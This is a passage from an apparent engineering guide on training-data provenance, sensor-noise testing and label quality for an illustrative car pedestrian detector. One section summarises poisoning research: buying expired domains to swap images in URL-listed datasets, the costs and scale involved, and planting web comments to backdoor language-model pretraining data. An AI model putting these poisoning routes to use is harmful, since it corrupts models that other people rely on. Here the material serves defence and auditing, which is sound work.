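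Different hashes also do not prove that two images are independent. *LENS-GRF* (2026) describes an audit of a public collection of acne photographs, in which matching hashes revealed identical files in different partitions. The audit could not rule out recropped copies, photographs from one session or repeat appearances by one patient. The carmaker's fifty near-identical frames of one pedestrian would also have fifty different hashes, so comparing hashes would not reveal a careless split.

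### Tracing a compressed copy to its source

Lossy compression changes a file's bytes, so the compressed file's hash won't match the raw file's. If the checking program had only the original manifest, it would report a million failures. The log must therefore link each derived file to its source. The NSA guidance recommends storing every permanently resized, cropped or flipped item as a new entry with its changes documented. The chain for frame 612377 might look like this.

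| File | Made from | Operation | Hash of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw image | Camera | Capture by test car 7 | 9f3ac2… |
| Stored copy | 9f3ac2… | JPEG encoder 3.1, quality 60 | b07e55… |
| Labels | b07e55… | Annotator 112, labelling tool 5.4 | 6c1d98… |
| Training input | b07e55… | Shrink to 1,280 × 720 pixels | e2904a… |

The third row shows that the annotator worked from the compressed copy, a fact missing from the labels themselves. If engineers later reject this compression setting, they can find every label that depends on it.

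A recorded link could be wrong, so the carmaker should make its processing reproducible, meaning that the same input, software version and settings always produce exactly the same bytes. An engineer can then compress 9f3ac2 again and check whether the result is b07e55. If it is, the stored copy differs from the raw image only by the approved compression. At a tenth of a second per image, repeating all million conversions would take one processor core about 28 hours, so there is little reason to check only a sample.

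Some software produces a different file each time it processes the same image, because it writes the current time into the file or splits work among processors that finish in an unpredictable order. Engineers can usually switch these features off. If they can't, they have to compare pixels within a tolerance instead of requiring an exact match, which lets an attacker make small changes undetected. Neither comparison is possible if the carmaker deletes the raw images to save disk space.

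### Damage from disks and chips

*Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) defines silent data corruption as a hardware fault that returns a valid but wrong value without a crash or an error message. The same can happen in storage, at measured rates that are low but not negligible for a large archive.

*An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack*, by Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, examined 1.53 million disks over 41 months from January 2004. Checksums found corrupt blocks on 0.86 per cent of the cheaper "nearline" disks and 0.065 per cent of the enterprise disks. The corrupt blocks were clustered, and often consecutive. Half of the affected disks had three or fewer corrupt blocks, but one had 33,000. The damage to the carmaker's data might therefore fall on a single night's recording instead of spreading evenly over the dataset.

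*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a 2007 test at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, in which computers wrote about 97 petabytes over six months and 128 megabytes were permanently corrupted. At the same rate, the carmaker's 12.6 terabytes would contain about 15 kilobytes of bad data, enough to damage a handful of images. Both measurements are old, and today's drives may do better or worse.

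*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that manufacturing defects cause about 1,000 chips per million in Google's data centres to silently compute wrong results. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 platforms. The median defective processor gave a wrong answer about once in every 51 days of checking. On one widely used server platform, a few days of testing before the machines went into service caught only 12 per cent of the defective ones. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* puts Meta's published rate at roughly 1 in 1,000 machines, which is close to Google's.

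If one processor in 1,000 is defective and the carmaker spreads its compression over 200 processors, there is about an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) that at least one of them is defective. An image corrupted by a defective processor will still receive a valid hash, because the program hashes the output after the error. If the processing is reproducible, engineers can also look for these errors by running the conversion on two different machines and investigating any image whose hashes differ.

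Hashing the data does not protect against faults during training. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so a wrong value can persist to the end even if every input file is intact. Such faults can occur every week or two in the largest training runs, which use thousands of chips, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake*. A pedestrian detector needs far fewer chips, but the carmaker should still test the finished model, because clean data do not guarantee a sound one.

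### Datasets that are lists of web addresses

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard case of failed provenance. For reasons of cost, privacy or copyright, the maintainers of many large image collections publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. The maintainer may have reviewed a harmless photograph, but whoever controls the address later can serve something else. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

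Control of an address is often for sale because domain names expire. In LAION-400M, a list of 408 million images, 0.71 per cent of the data sat on expired domains. An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of the dataset, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year, and at least 0.05 per cent for $1,000. Older lists had a larger share of their data on expired domains, including 4.51 per cent of the images in FaceScrub, from 2014. New lists were also vulnerable, partly because they can take a long time to compile. COYO-700M took nearly a year, and on the day of its release $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1 per cent of its images.

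To find out whether anybody still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served no images. In a separate local experiment, replacing 1,000 LAION-400M images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. The team also looked for signs of an earlier attack and found none. In the dataset they could check most closely, the one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

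Their remedy was for maintainers to publish a SHA-256 hash for every image and for users to discard any download that does not match its hash. Six of the ten datasets now publish such hashes, and the most popular download tool has an option to check them. But three datasets released after the first version of the work had none. Publishing hashes is also not always enough. Two of the oldest datasets already had them, but most of the download scripts in circulation ignored them.

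Strict checking also discards usable data. Carlini and colleagues had kept the original images of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018, and in 2023 they downloaded the collection again. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. The other 1.8 million had changed, though many such changes are harmless, as when a website resizes its pictures. A hash cannot distinguish these from an attack, so a user who rejected every mismatch would discard nearly two-thirds of the images still online. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same after small visual changes, would save more images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture to match one.

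Storing the files instead of links to them avoids the problem. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) archives its images, which it can do because they are out of copyright. Other publishers have less freedom, and when LAION (2024) released a cleaned version of its 5-billion-image collection, it was still a list of links. To get 100,000 images from a collection published as links, *Theia* (2026) had to build a downloader that rejected partial files and error pages saved as pictures, and replaced each dead link with another. Two teams doing this a year apart would end up with different datasets under the same name.

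Text gathered by crawling the web may have no trusted original to hash. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text planted in public comments would reach a language model's training data. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5 per cent of those survived filtering. Multiplying the three gives about 0.13 per cent of all pages. That is enough to be a concern, because earlier work had planted a backdoor with 250 documents, and an attacker would need to post on roughly 190,000 pages to get that many through. Hashing the text on arrival would not reveal the poison, because it would already be in the text.

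### Bought-in data and pretrained models

The carmaker records its own road footage, but it may also buy 200,000 night images from a supplier and start from a model that someone else trained on web pictures. Its records for those images and that model begin at delivery. It can hash what arrives and later prove that nothing has changed since, but for anything earlier it needs evidence from whoever supplied them.

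The carmaker should use the purchase contract to obtain the history of images it buys. It can require the supplier to provide raw originals, a manifest signed at capture and the names of subcontractors, and to report any later corrections. If the supplier has only compressed files, the team should record this in the log and treat the missing history as a known gap.

The NSA guidance suggests requiring formal certification that data and models are "free from known compromised data". A supplier who never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign this, because it covers only known compromises. The guidance also asks suppliers to describe how they filter data and to provide test results showing that the filtering works, which is more useful. It advises organisations not to use web-crawled data if they cannot do the necessary checks, at least until there are better ways to establish trust.

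Pretrained models are harder to verify, because the buyer usually cannot see the training data. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. By checking the signature, a carmaker can confirm that it has the unaltered file NVIDIA released, but not that the images used to train the model were sound.

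The UK government's code allows organisations to use a poorly documented component, but they must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add mitigating controls. They must also rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. For the detector, the controls would include screening the model for planted behaviour. The carmaker could also train a second detector from scratch on its own images. If that detector meets the 12 per cent limit on missed pedestrians, convenience is a weak reason in a safety case for starting from an untraceable model.

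### What an assessor can ask to see

An assessor can use existing guidance to decide most of what to request from a developer. Under the UK code, developers must keep an audit trail for datasets and models, manage versions, and publish hashes for model components that they share. For public training data, they should record at least the source, such as the web address, and the date and time of collection. These records are useful because people often discover poisoning after training. If a warning names a source, the developer can check whether its own data includes it.

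In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum contents for an AI "software bill of materials", a structured inventory of a system's components. The minimum contents include each model's producer, version, lineage and hash, and a signature from whoever compiled the inventory. According to *AIBOM Fields Explained*, a guide by the software company Redwerk, dataset entries also include a hash and provenance. The G7 list is not mandatory, but an assessor can reasonably ask why a supplier has left something out.

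| Request | Check | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest signed at capture | Verify the signature and recompute every hash | Damage or tampering since capture |
| Change log | Compare it with a hash that the assessor received earlier | Somebody has rewritten the log |
| Conversion records | Compress the raw images again and compare hashes | An unrecorded step or a faulty chip |
| Test report | Match its dataset version to the files on disk | The score belongs to other images |
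| List of permissions | Look for anyone who can both edit data and sign manifests | One person could alter data and approve the change |
| Supplier file | Find where each purchased item's history begins | Reliance on a supplier's word |

Paperwork can be complete even though nobody runs the checks. So the assessor should also change one pixel of one image in a copy of the training archive, without telling the engineers which image, and ask them to start a training run on that copy. The run should stop, and the engineers should be able to name the image and restore it from a backup.

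## Measuring sensor noise and testing what it does to the model

An image can match its recorded hash and still be of little use, because on a dark road a camera may collect so little light that noise hides a pedestrian. The carmaker allows noise to raise the detector's miss rate by at most 0.4 percentage points, so its engineers need to know how noisy the production camera is and how much noise the detector can tolerate.

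### Where sensor noise comes from

Light reaches a camera as photons, which release electrons in each pixel of the sensor. The photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects 100 electrons on average might collect 92 in one exposure and 107 in the next. Engineers call this variation shot noise, and no sensor can avoid it because it comes from the light itself. The electronics that measure the charge add readout noise, even when no light reaches the sensor. Heat also releases electrons, and *Noise-Aware Merging of High Dynamic Range Image Stacks without Camera Calibration* (2020) groups the resulting noise with the other kinds that do not depend on scene brightness.

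Some errors have a pattern. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) includes row noise, an error shared by a whole row of pixels, and the rounding error from converting charge to a whole number. A particular pixel may also read slightly high in every frame, which is called fixed-pattern noise. Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces shot noise, but averaging along a row doesn't reduce row noise because every pixel in the row has the same error.

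Dirt and weather interfere with light before it reaches the sensor. Fog lowers contrast across the scene, while mud on the lens hides one part of it. Mud stays in the same place from frame to frame, whereas grain changes. A person on a collision course with the car also stays at nearly the same place in the image, so one splash could hide them in all ten frames in which the detector has to find them.

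Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses, so it works in the dark. According to *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, heavy rain, fog and snow can degrade it, and it gets few returns from distant objects. Radar still works in darkness and bad weather but has lower spatial resolution than lidar or a camera. Adding a second sensor does not always limit the effect of noise in the first. If the system merges the sensors' data before making a separate decision from each, an error in one sensor's data can spread into the combined data.

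### Why dark and distant people disappear first

The usual model adds a part that grows with the light to a part that stays constant. *Reconstructing the Noise Manifold for Image Denoising* (2020) explains that the variance of shot noise equals the signal level. If a pixel collects S electrons on average and the readout noise has a standard deviation of r electrons, then

noise variance = S + r²

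signal-to-noise ratio = S / √(S + r²)

A readout noise of 3 electrons hardly matters when the signal is 100 electrons. It lowers the signal-to-noise ratio from 10 to 100/√109, or about 9.6. When the signal is 10 electrons, it lowers the ratio from about 3.2 to 10/√19, or about 2.3.

Distance makes this worse in two ways. On an unlit road, a person 60 metres away receives about a ninth of the headlamp light that they would at 20 metres, and they cover fewer pixels. Suppose a hand covers 36 pixels at 20 metres and its light produces 90 electrons in each. At 60 metres it covers 4 pixels and produces 10 electrons in each. Averaging N pixels with independent noise multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by √N, so the ratio for the whole hand falls from about 54 to 4.6. These figures are illustrative, like all those for the carmaker's camera and detector. The detector depends on the difference between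 the hand and whatever is behind it, which may be much smaller than the signal from the hand.

### Measuring the real camera

A camera reports pixel values rather than electron counts, and in those units the noise variance is ax + b, where x is the noise-free pixel value minus the camera's constant offset. *RAW-Domain Degradation Models for Realistic Smartphone Super-Resolution* (2026) describes a normal distribution with this variance as a widely adopted noise model for modern sensors. Both a and b change with the gain, the amplification a camera applies in dim light.

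Engineers can find a and b without special equipment. In the procedure from *Rawgment* (2022), they photograph a colour chart in rapid bursts, then calculate the mean and variance of each pixel over time. They repeat this at different gains and exposure times. They compare each pixel with itself, rather than with other pixels in the same patch, because the lens makes some parts of the patch brighter than others.

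Suppose that at one gain setting, the carmaker's dark patch has a mean of 20 and a variance of 76, while a brighter patch has a mean of 200 and a variance of 436. The line between them has slope a = (436 − 76)/(200 − 20) = 2, so the camera reports two units per electron. The line meets the vertical axis at b = 36, so the readout noise is √36 = 6 units, or 3 electrons.

The fitted line does not capture all of the sensor's noise. *RAW-Domain Degradation Models for Realistic Smartphone Super-Resolution* calibrates each colour channel separately and interpolates between gain settings, because measuring every setting would be laborious. *Rawgment* found no significant difference between its sensor's colour channels, so it pooled them. The carmaker has to check which approach suits its camera. Engineers need frames taken in darkness to find fixed-pattern noise. *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for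 Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) uses such frames to calibrate the sensor pixel by pixel. Engineers should also measure several production cameras at high and low temperatures, because one good sample in the laboratory may be less noisy than the cameras customers get.

The carmaker can ask its camera supplier for measurements made under EMVA 1288, a European Machine Vision Association standard. The standard's linear edition covers dark noise, gain and quantum efficiency (the share of photons that the sensor converts to electrons). This edition applies only to cameras whose output rises in proportion to the light. Some car cameras compress bright values to cope with oncoming headlamps, so their suppliers may need the companion edition instead.

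### Adding noise in measured steps

The engineers first decide what range of noise to cover in each subgroup. Suppose recordings from production cars show that dark coats on distant pedestrians at night produce between 15 and 40 electrons per pixel. The test must then go down to 15 electrons, and preferably a little lower, to show how abruptly the detector fails below the range it has to handle.

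Testers should add sensor noise to raw images, before the camera's software sharpens them and fills in missing colours. That processing turns noise that was independent at each pixel into blotches several pixels wide, which adding independent noise afterwards would not reproduce.

A recorded image also contains noise already. To simulate a darker scene, an engineer multiplies the pixel values by a fraction f, but this multiplies the existing noise variance by f². The result is cleaner than a real photograph taken in that light, so the engineer must make up the difference:

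variance to add = (fS + r²) − f²(S + r²) = f(1 − f)S + (1 − f²)r²

If S is 100, r is 3 and the light falls by half, a real image would have a noise variance of 50 + 9 = 59. Halving the recorded values leaves a variance of 109/4 = 27.25, so the engineer adds noise with a variance of 31.75 to make up the difference. The test would be too harsh if the engineer added the full 59, and too easy if they added nothing.

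The engineers now run the unchanged detector on 4,000 distant night pedestrians at each level.

| Light compared with the recording | Electrons per pixel on a dark coat | Signal-to-noise ratio | Pedestrians missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 5.7 | 400 | 10.0% |
| 75% | 30 | 4.8 | 402 | 10.05% |
| 50% | 20 | 3.7 | 406 | 10.15% |
| 37.5% | 15 | 3.1 | 436 | 10.9% |
| 25% | 10 | 2.3 | 544 | 13.6% |

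The miss rate stays almost flat as the light falls to 20 electrons, then climbs. At 15 electrons it has risen by 0.9 points, more than twice the acceptance margin, so the detector fails the test. Its miss rate of 10.9 per cent is still below the overall limit of 12, but the remaining 1.1 points are reserved for label errors, compression and sampling uncertainty.

At 20 electrons the rise is only 0.15 points, but the engineers have to allow for chance. Suppose the detector missed ten people it had found in the original images and found four it had missed. The net change is six people, with a standard error of about √(10 + 4) = 3.7. The upper 95 per cent confidence limit is about 12 people, or 0.3 points, which is still within the margin. Because the same people appear at both noise levels, this estimate is much more precise than one from two separate groups of 4,000. The engineers should also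 repeat the test with fresh random noise, in case the first draw happened to give a good result.

They should apply the margin at every level in the required range, not to the average, because someone who lives on an unlit lane may do most of their night driving at the dark end of that range.

In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) treat a drop in the score as a sign that new test data are effective. They extended the test sets for a stop-sign recogniser and a model that finds railway tracks, using a set of measures that included sensitivity to noise, and measured performance dropped in both cases. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the miss rate on a deliberately difficult test set does not estimate the miss rate on the road, so the carmaker should keep the two rates separate.

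### EASA's tests of training and operation

European aviation guidance has separate objectives for noise in the training data and noise in a finished model's inputs during use. These objectives, LM-11 and LM-12, are easy to confuse because both concern stability.

LM-11 calls for an analysis of the learning algorithm's stability. EASA lists replaced data points, added noise and labelling errors among the changes in training data that could make learning unstable, alongside other causes such as the model's random starting values. Engineers have to retrain the model to test this. Suppose the carmaker trains its detector five times on unchanged data and gets miss rates between 9.8 and 10.2 per cent. It then trains five more times with measured noise added to the training images and gets rates between 9.7 and 10.3 per cent, so the noise has made little difference. If one of the runs with added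 noise had given a rate of 14 per cent, the carmaker would have reason to worry about every later update, even if the model now in the car was good.

LM-12 concerns the trained model. Engineers keep the model fixed and disturb its inputs, for example with sensor noise, as in the test at graded light levels. The tests must cover the whole operational design domain, including ordinary, edge and corner cases. A learning process can pass LM-11 by producing much the same model every time, but that model can still fail LM-12 because it performs poorly on dark images.

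Objective IMP-09 repeats the check on the version of the model that will run in service, since converting a model for smaller hardware can change how it responds to noise. LM-13 separately covers adverse conditions such as snow and fog, and inputs outside the expected range.

Issue 02 is only guidance, but it already affects projects. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer), EASA applies the concept paper's objectives to individual applications through special conditions and certification review items until formal rules exist. EASA (2026) has since released a proposed Issue 03, with comments due by 12 August, so applicants should check whether it changes the wording.

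### What corruption benchmarks have found

Researchers have run graded tests of this kind for years. *Failure or Drift?* (2026) credits ImageNet-C, a collection of deliberately damaged photographs, with making adjustable corruptions a practical way to test robustness. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports that later teams adapted these corruptions for object detection, mostly using COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. One team instead based its corruptions on real camera damage, and another produced versions for infrared images. Scores on the early benchmarks come from old models, but newer studies still use the same basic design.

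*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applied 12 kinds of camera degradation, each at five strengths, to ten driving clips, making 600 corrupted clips. Each corrupted clip lines up pixel for pixel with its clean original, so a researcher can attribute a changed detection to the corruption. The clips include day and night driving in towns, in the country and on freeways. But they show only ten drives, so a detector that copes with all 600 clips could still fail on a street that looks different.

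*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) turns vague conditions into test settings that others can repeat. One lidar test shifts 1, 3 or 5 per cent of the measured points by random errors with a standard deviation of 2 metres. Another test adds small errors to the vehicle's recorded position and rotation. Such settings allow fair comparisons between models, but they do not establish that a particular lidar ever makes errors of that size, which is why the carmaker started by measuring its own camera.

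An average can hide a drop in performance on one class of object, as results from October 2026 show. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a method for making lidar detectors more robust, using six kinds of corruption at the fourth of five strengths. On the KITTI driving dataset, average precision for cars in corrupted scans rose from 61.03 to 64.35 with one detector and from 62.17 to 67.10 with another. Scores rose in all six combinations of detector and object class on KITTI, and in five of six on a second dataset, ONCE. The exception was one detector's score for pedestrians, which fell from 4.19 to 3.87.

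A fall of 0.32 points may matter little in itself. The score of 4.19 matters more because average precision runs to 100, and a detector scoring that low was already close to useless for finding pedestrians in that test. The study also scored all six corruptions together in one mixed set, which is reasonable for comparing methods, but an engineer could not tell from the result whether fog or some other corruption degraded detection.

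*CrowdCC* (2026) compared how crowd-counting models responded to 23 corruptions, which make 253 pairs. Only one pair, lens flare and haze, had a correlation above 0.90, and seven more were between 0.80 and 0.90. Even within the same family of corruptions, the median correlation was only 0.659. A model that does well under one corruption may therefore still do badly under another that looks similar, so the carmaker can't safely drop many tests as duplicates.

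### Does synthetic noise predict real failures?

Software can probably imitate sensor noise well enough, provided engineers have calibrated the noise model on the right camera. The physics is well understood, and *Rawgment* reports that its calibrated model represented real sensor noise precisely enough for its purpose. Weather is harder to imitate. Rain changes the road's reflections, leaves drops on the windscreen and changes what people wear, and a program that draws streaks over a dry street reproduces none of these effects.

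*CrowdCC* tried to make its synthetic weather more realistic by comparing it with photographs of real rain and snow. For each kind of weather, the team chose two measures of appearance that distinguished real bad weather from clear conditions, then required every strength of the synthetic weather to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real images on both measures. The team acknowledges that this does not test whether the models that do best in synthetic rain also do best in real rain.

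*Failure or Drift?* cites earlier research on labelling every pixel of an image, in which results for synthetic and real corruptions agreed well overall but not for some particular corruptions. That is enough for a researcher comparing the general robustness of two models, but not for a carmaker, because accurate results for blur and grain won't protect a pedestrian in fog if the results for artificial fog are wrong.

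The same work covers systems that use a moving camera to map their surroundings and track their own position. An error in one frame can affect everything that follows, so the work checks whether synthetic and real damage cause similar failures and rank the methods in the same order. The errors are not expected to match in size. They do need to match when the test is used for an acceptance margin, because 0.4 points is an absolute figure. A test could rank ten detectors correctly and still give the wrong result on whether the best one passes.

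The carmaker can check its simulation against real footage. Its engineers could place dummies in dark coats 60 metres from a parked car at dusk, in front of many different backgrounds, and film them as the light fades. They would then darken the early frames artificially and compare the detector's misses with those in the later frames. If it misses 11 per cent of the dummies in the artificial images and 15 per cent in the real ones, the simulation is missing something, perhaps the blur from a longer camera exposure. The check does not cover the vibration of a moving car or the movement of pedestrians, but it is inexpensive and could expose a serious mistake.

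### Reducing the harm from noise

The carmaker's detector passed at 20 electrons and failed at 15, so the direct remedy is to collect more light. A lens that gathers a third more would turn 15 electrons into 20 and restore the signal-to-noise ratio to 3.7. Halving the readout noise instead would raise the ratio to 15/√17.25, or 3.6. A longer exposure also collects more light, but it blurs moving objects. Hardware changes have to come early in a project, because a new camera requires new calibration and possibly new training images.

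Denoising software is cheaper. The simplest kind replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbours, which is risky for small objects. At 60 metres, the hand covers a 2 × 2 block of pixels. Averaging over 3 × 3 pixels reduces the noise to a third but also mixes the hand with background, which reduces the contrast between them to 4/9, so the hand stands out 4/3 times as well as before. Averaging over 5 × 5 pixels would make the picture look smoother to an engineer but the pedestrian harder to find, because the noise falls to a fifth and the contrast to 4/25, so the hand stands out only 0.8 times as well as it did with no filter.

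More sophisticated denoisers adapt to the image, but they need an estimate of its noise level. *Reconstructing the Noise Manifold for Image Denoising* points out that many algorithms wrongly treat noise as equal everywhere. *Combining Pre- and Post-Demosaicking Noise Removal for RAW Video* (2024) notes that the noise model is usually unknown for video from an uncontrolled source. The carmaker could calibrate a denoiser for its own camera, but would have to guess the settings for the 200,000 night images it might buy. If it uses a denoiser, it should train and test the detector on denoised images and run the same software in the car.

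Engineers can also add noise to the training images so that the detector learns to cope with it. The measured noise model can provide realistic examples of scenes that were too dark to film often. However, the lidar study's pedestrian result shows that work to improve robustness can make results worse for one class. The detector may also learn the peculiarities of the noise generator. If the engineers use the same generator for training and testing, they may see a large improvement that disappears on a real dark road, so the final test needs real images with naturally high noise. EASA also warns that correcting or extending the data after a test may require a new, independent test set.

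Many teams instead remove noisy images from the training data, but then the detector can't learn from conditions it will meet on the road. Suppose the carmaker deletes the grainiest 30 per cent of its night images. Training may go more smoothly, and the miss rate may even fall on clean test images, but the deleted images are the best source of information about how a dark coat looks at 15 electrons. Sahu and Carlan avoid losing coverage in their test data by adding noisy examples without removing any others.

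The objection is strongest for images in which a person is faint but visible, and weaker where the camera recorded nothing recognisable. An annotator may have drawn a box there by looking at the next frame, and training on it could teach the detector to find people in empty patches of darkness. The engineers can justify removing that example from training, but it should stay in the test set. To settle less obvious cases, they can train one detector on all the images and another on the cleaned set, then compare them on real noisy images that were in neither training set.

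If none of these measures brings the miss rate within the margin, the carmaker can restrict the conditions in which the system operates, for example by switching automatic braking to a warning-only mode when the camera's gain exceeds a tested level. But the gain depends on the brightness of the whole scene, so bright shop windows can keep it low while a person in a dark coat stands in an unlit doorway. Automatic braking would then stay on, even if light from the coat produced only 10 electrons per pixel.

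## Finding label errors and limiting their effect

A person in an unlit doorway is as hard for an annotator to see as for the detector. The carmaker allows label errors to raise the miss rate for distant night pedestrians by 0.3 percentage points, which means that at most 2 per cent of those pedestrians may lack a box. (All the carmaker's figures remain illustrative.)

The labels in real driving data can be much worse. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, re-annotated pedestrians in 1,497 images from the KITTI driving dataset. These images originally had 896 pedestrian boxes, but the team found 228 people with no box and 156 with a badly placed one. These counts leave out anyone under 25 pixels tall and the regions that KITTI's creators chose not to label.

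### How labels go wrong

If the contractor's instructions ask for "every pedestrian", one annotator may include a man pushing a bicycle and another may leave him out. Annotators may also disagree about how small an object to label. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They first asked annotators to mark every visible object, but the results depended on how hard each person looked for things a few dozen pixels across, so they limited the task to objects that stand out on first viewing. That limit would be dangerous for the carmaker, because a pedestrian 60 metres away at night does not stand out. Its instructions should instead ask for everybody within a set distance, such as 70 metres, which a lidar on the test car can measure.

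Tired annotators probably overlook small figures before large ones. In the KITTI images, annotators overlooked 341 pedestrians outside the unlabelled regions, of whom 228 were at least 25 pixels tall and 91 at least 40. Annotation quality also depends on skill. *Impact of Radiologist Experience on AI Annotation Quality in Chest Radiographs* found that more experienced radiologists generally drew better annotations, particularly of complex structures, while less experienced staff did well on simple ones. The carmaker could similarly give its darkest images to its best annotators.

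Loose boxes also do the most harm when the person is distant. Engineers usually score a box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover. If an annotator draws every box 4 pixels too large on each side, the score is 0.90 for a nearby person 100 pixels wide and 300 tall, but 0.44 for a distant person 10 pixels wide and 30 tall. Penquitt and colleagues counted any score below 0.5 as an error.

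Automatic labelling is cheaper but can repeat one mistake across a whole dataset. *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset* explains that several large X-ray collections were labelled by software that processes radiologists' reports, which can make mistakes when the reports contain ambiguous terms or hurried grammar. *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026) tested a method that spreads existing labels to similar-looking objects. The method was best at finding label errors in Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with fairly complete labels, and worst on KITTI, because it inherited the bias of the original annotations.

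Human review does not remove all such mistakes, because people tend to accept suggestions. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) compared annotators who saw a proposed class with others who did not. Seeing the proposal raised the share of votes for that class by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects in the COCO photographs, but had no such effect in KITTI.

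### Random errors and systematic ones

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 1,250 of them pushing bicycles, and annotators did not draw a box around 1,000 of the 10,000. If they missed people at random, about 1,125 of the 1,250 people with bicycles have a box. A detector that learns these frequencies gives a person with a bicycle a score of about 0.9, so it still detects them if it reports anything above 0.5.

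Now suppose that all 1,000 missing boxes belong to people pushing bicycles, because the instructions defined a pedestrian as somebody "without a vehicle". Only 250 of the 1,250 people pushing bicycles have a box, so the detector learns to give them a score of about 0.2 and ignores them all. Both datasets have an overall error rate of 10 per cent, but the detector learns a false rule from the second. If the test labels follow the same instructions, a detector that correctly finds these people gets a worse test result, because each detection counts as a false alarm.

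Random errors can do harm. If the detector needed a score of 0.95 before braking, omitting a tenth of the boxes at random could be enough to suppress detections. But systematic errors deserve more of the carmaker's attention, and they seem to be common. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used datasets and concluded that the errors were mostly systematic.

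### Clear instructions and double annotation

Good labelling instructions prevent errors that later checks would have to find. The carmaker should first try the instructions on a few hundred difficult images, but still expect to revise them later. Volkov and colleagues trained their own annotators and started from earlier analyses of ImageNet's faults, yet they had to change their guidelines repeatedly. They then began a second pass over images they had already labelled. If the carmaker records which version of the instructions was used for each label, it can find the labels that a revision affects.

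Simple questions help annotators label more accurately. In the 2025 KITTI study, annotators who answered only "Is the object a pedestrian?" introduced several hundred new errors. The team got better labels by asking separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing. This took 57 seconds of work per box instead of 38 and collected 22 answers instead of 11, so some of the improvement probably came from the extra answers.

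The next check is to have two or more people label the same images without seeing each other's work. The percentage of matching answers can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators each judge 1,000 patches of night images. They agree on a person in 40 and on no person in 920, and disagree on 40. They agree 96 per cent of the time, but mostly about empty road. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. *Label Convergence* (2024) gives it as

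α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. Here each annotator reports a person in 6 per cent of patches, so chance alone would produce disagreement in 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or 11.3 per cent. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/11.3, or about 0.65.

*Assessing Data Quality of Annotations with Krippendorff Alpha* (2019) treats 0.67 as good and 0.8 or above as very good, so these two annotators fall just short. It also adapts alpha to bounding boxes by comparing which pixels each annotator put inside a box, which accounts for missed boxes and differences in size. To find an annotator who needs help, engineers recalculate alpha without each person in turn. If alpha rises when they leave someone out, that person disagrees with the others unusually often, though the others may be wrong.

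Low agreement can also mean that annotators lack information. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), three people judged activations of an emergency braking system. All three gave the same rating in over two-thirds of cases. The paper suggests that they disagreed on others partly because they saw only overhead reconstructions of the traffic, without the driver's view. The carmaker's annotators might agree more often if they could see raw images and the frames before and after.

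Labelling everything twice is expensive. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) had all five of its annotators label a control group of 5,400 people and 3,000 vehicles, used the results to correct individual biases, and had a single annotator label each of the rest. However, comparing annotators cannot expose a mistake they all make, such as following the same bad rule about bicycles. Volkov and colleagues note that majority voting reduces random errors but leaves systematic bias.

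### How many labels to audit

An audit estimates how many errors remain. Somebody who didn't produce the labels, and who has the raw images and plenty of time, checks a random sample. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independently chosen labels are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

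(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the auditor finds no errors in 300 labels, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate is below 3/300, or 1 per cent. One error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

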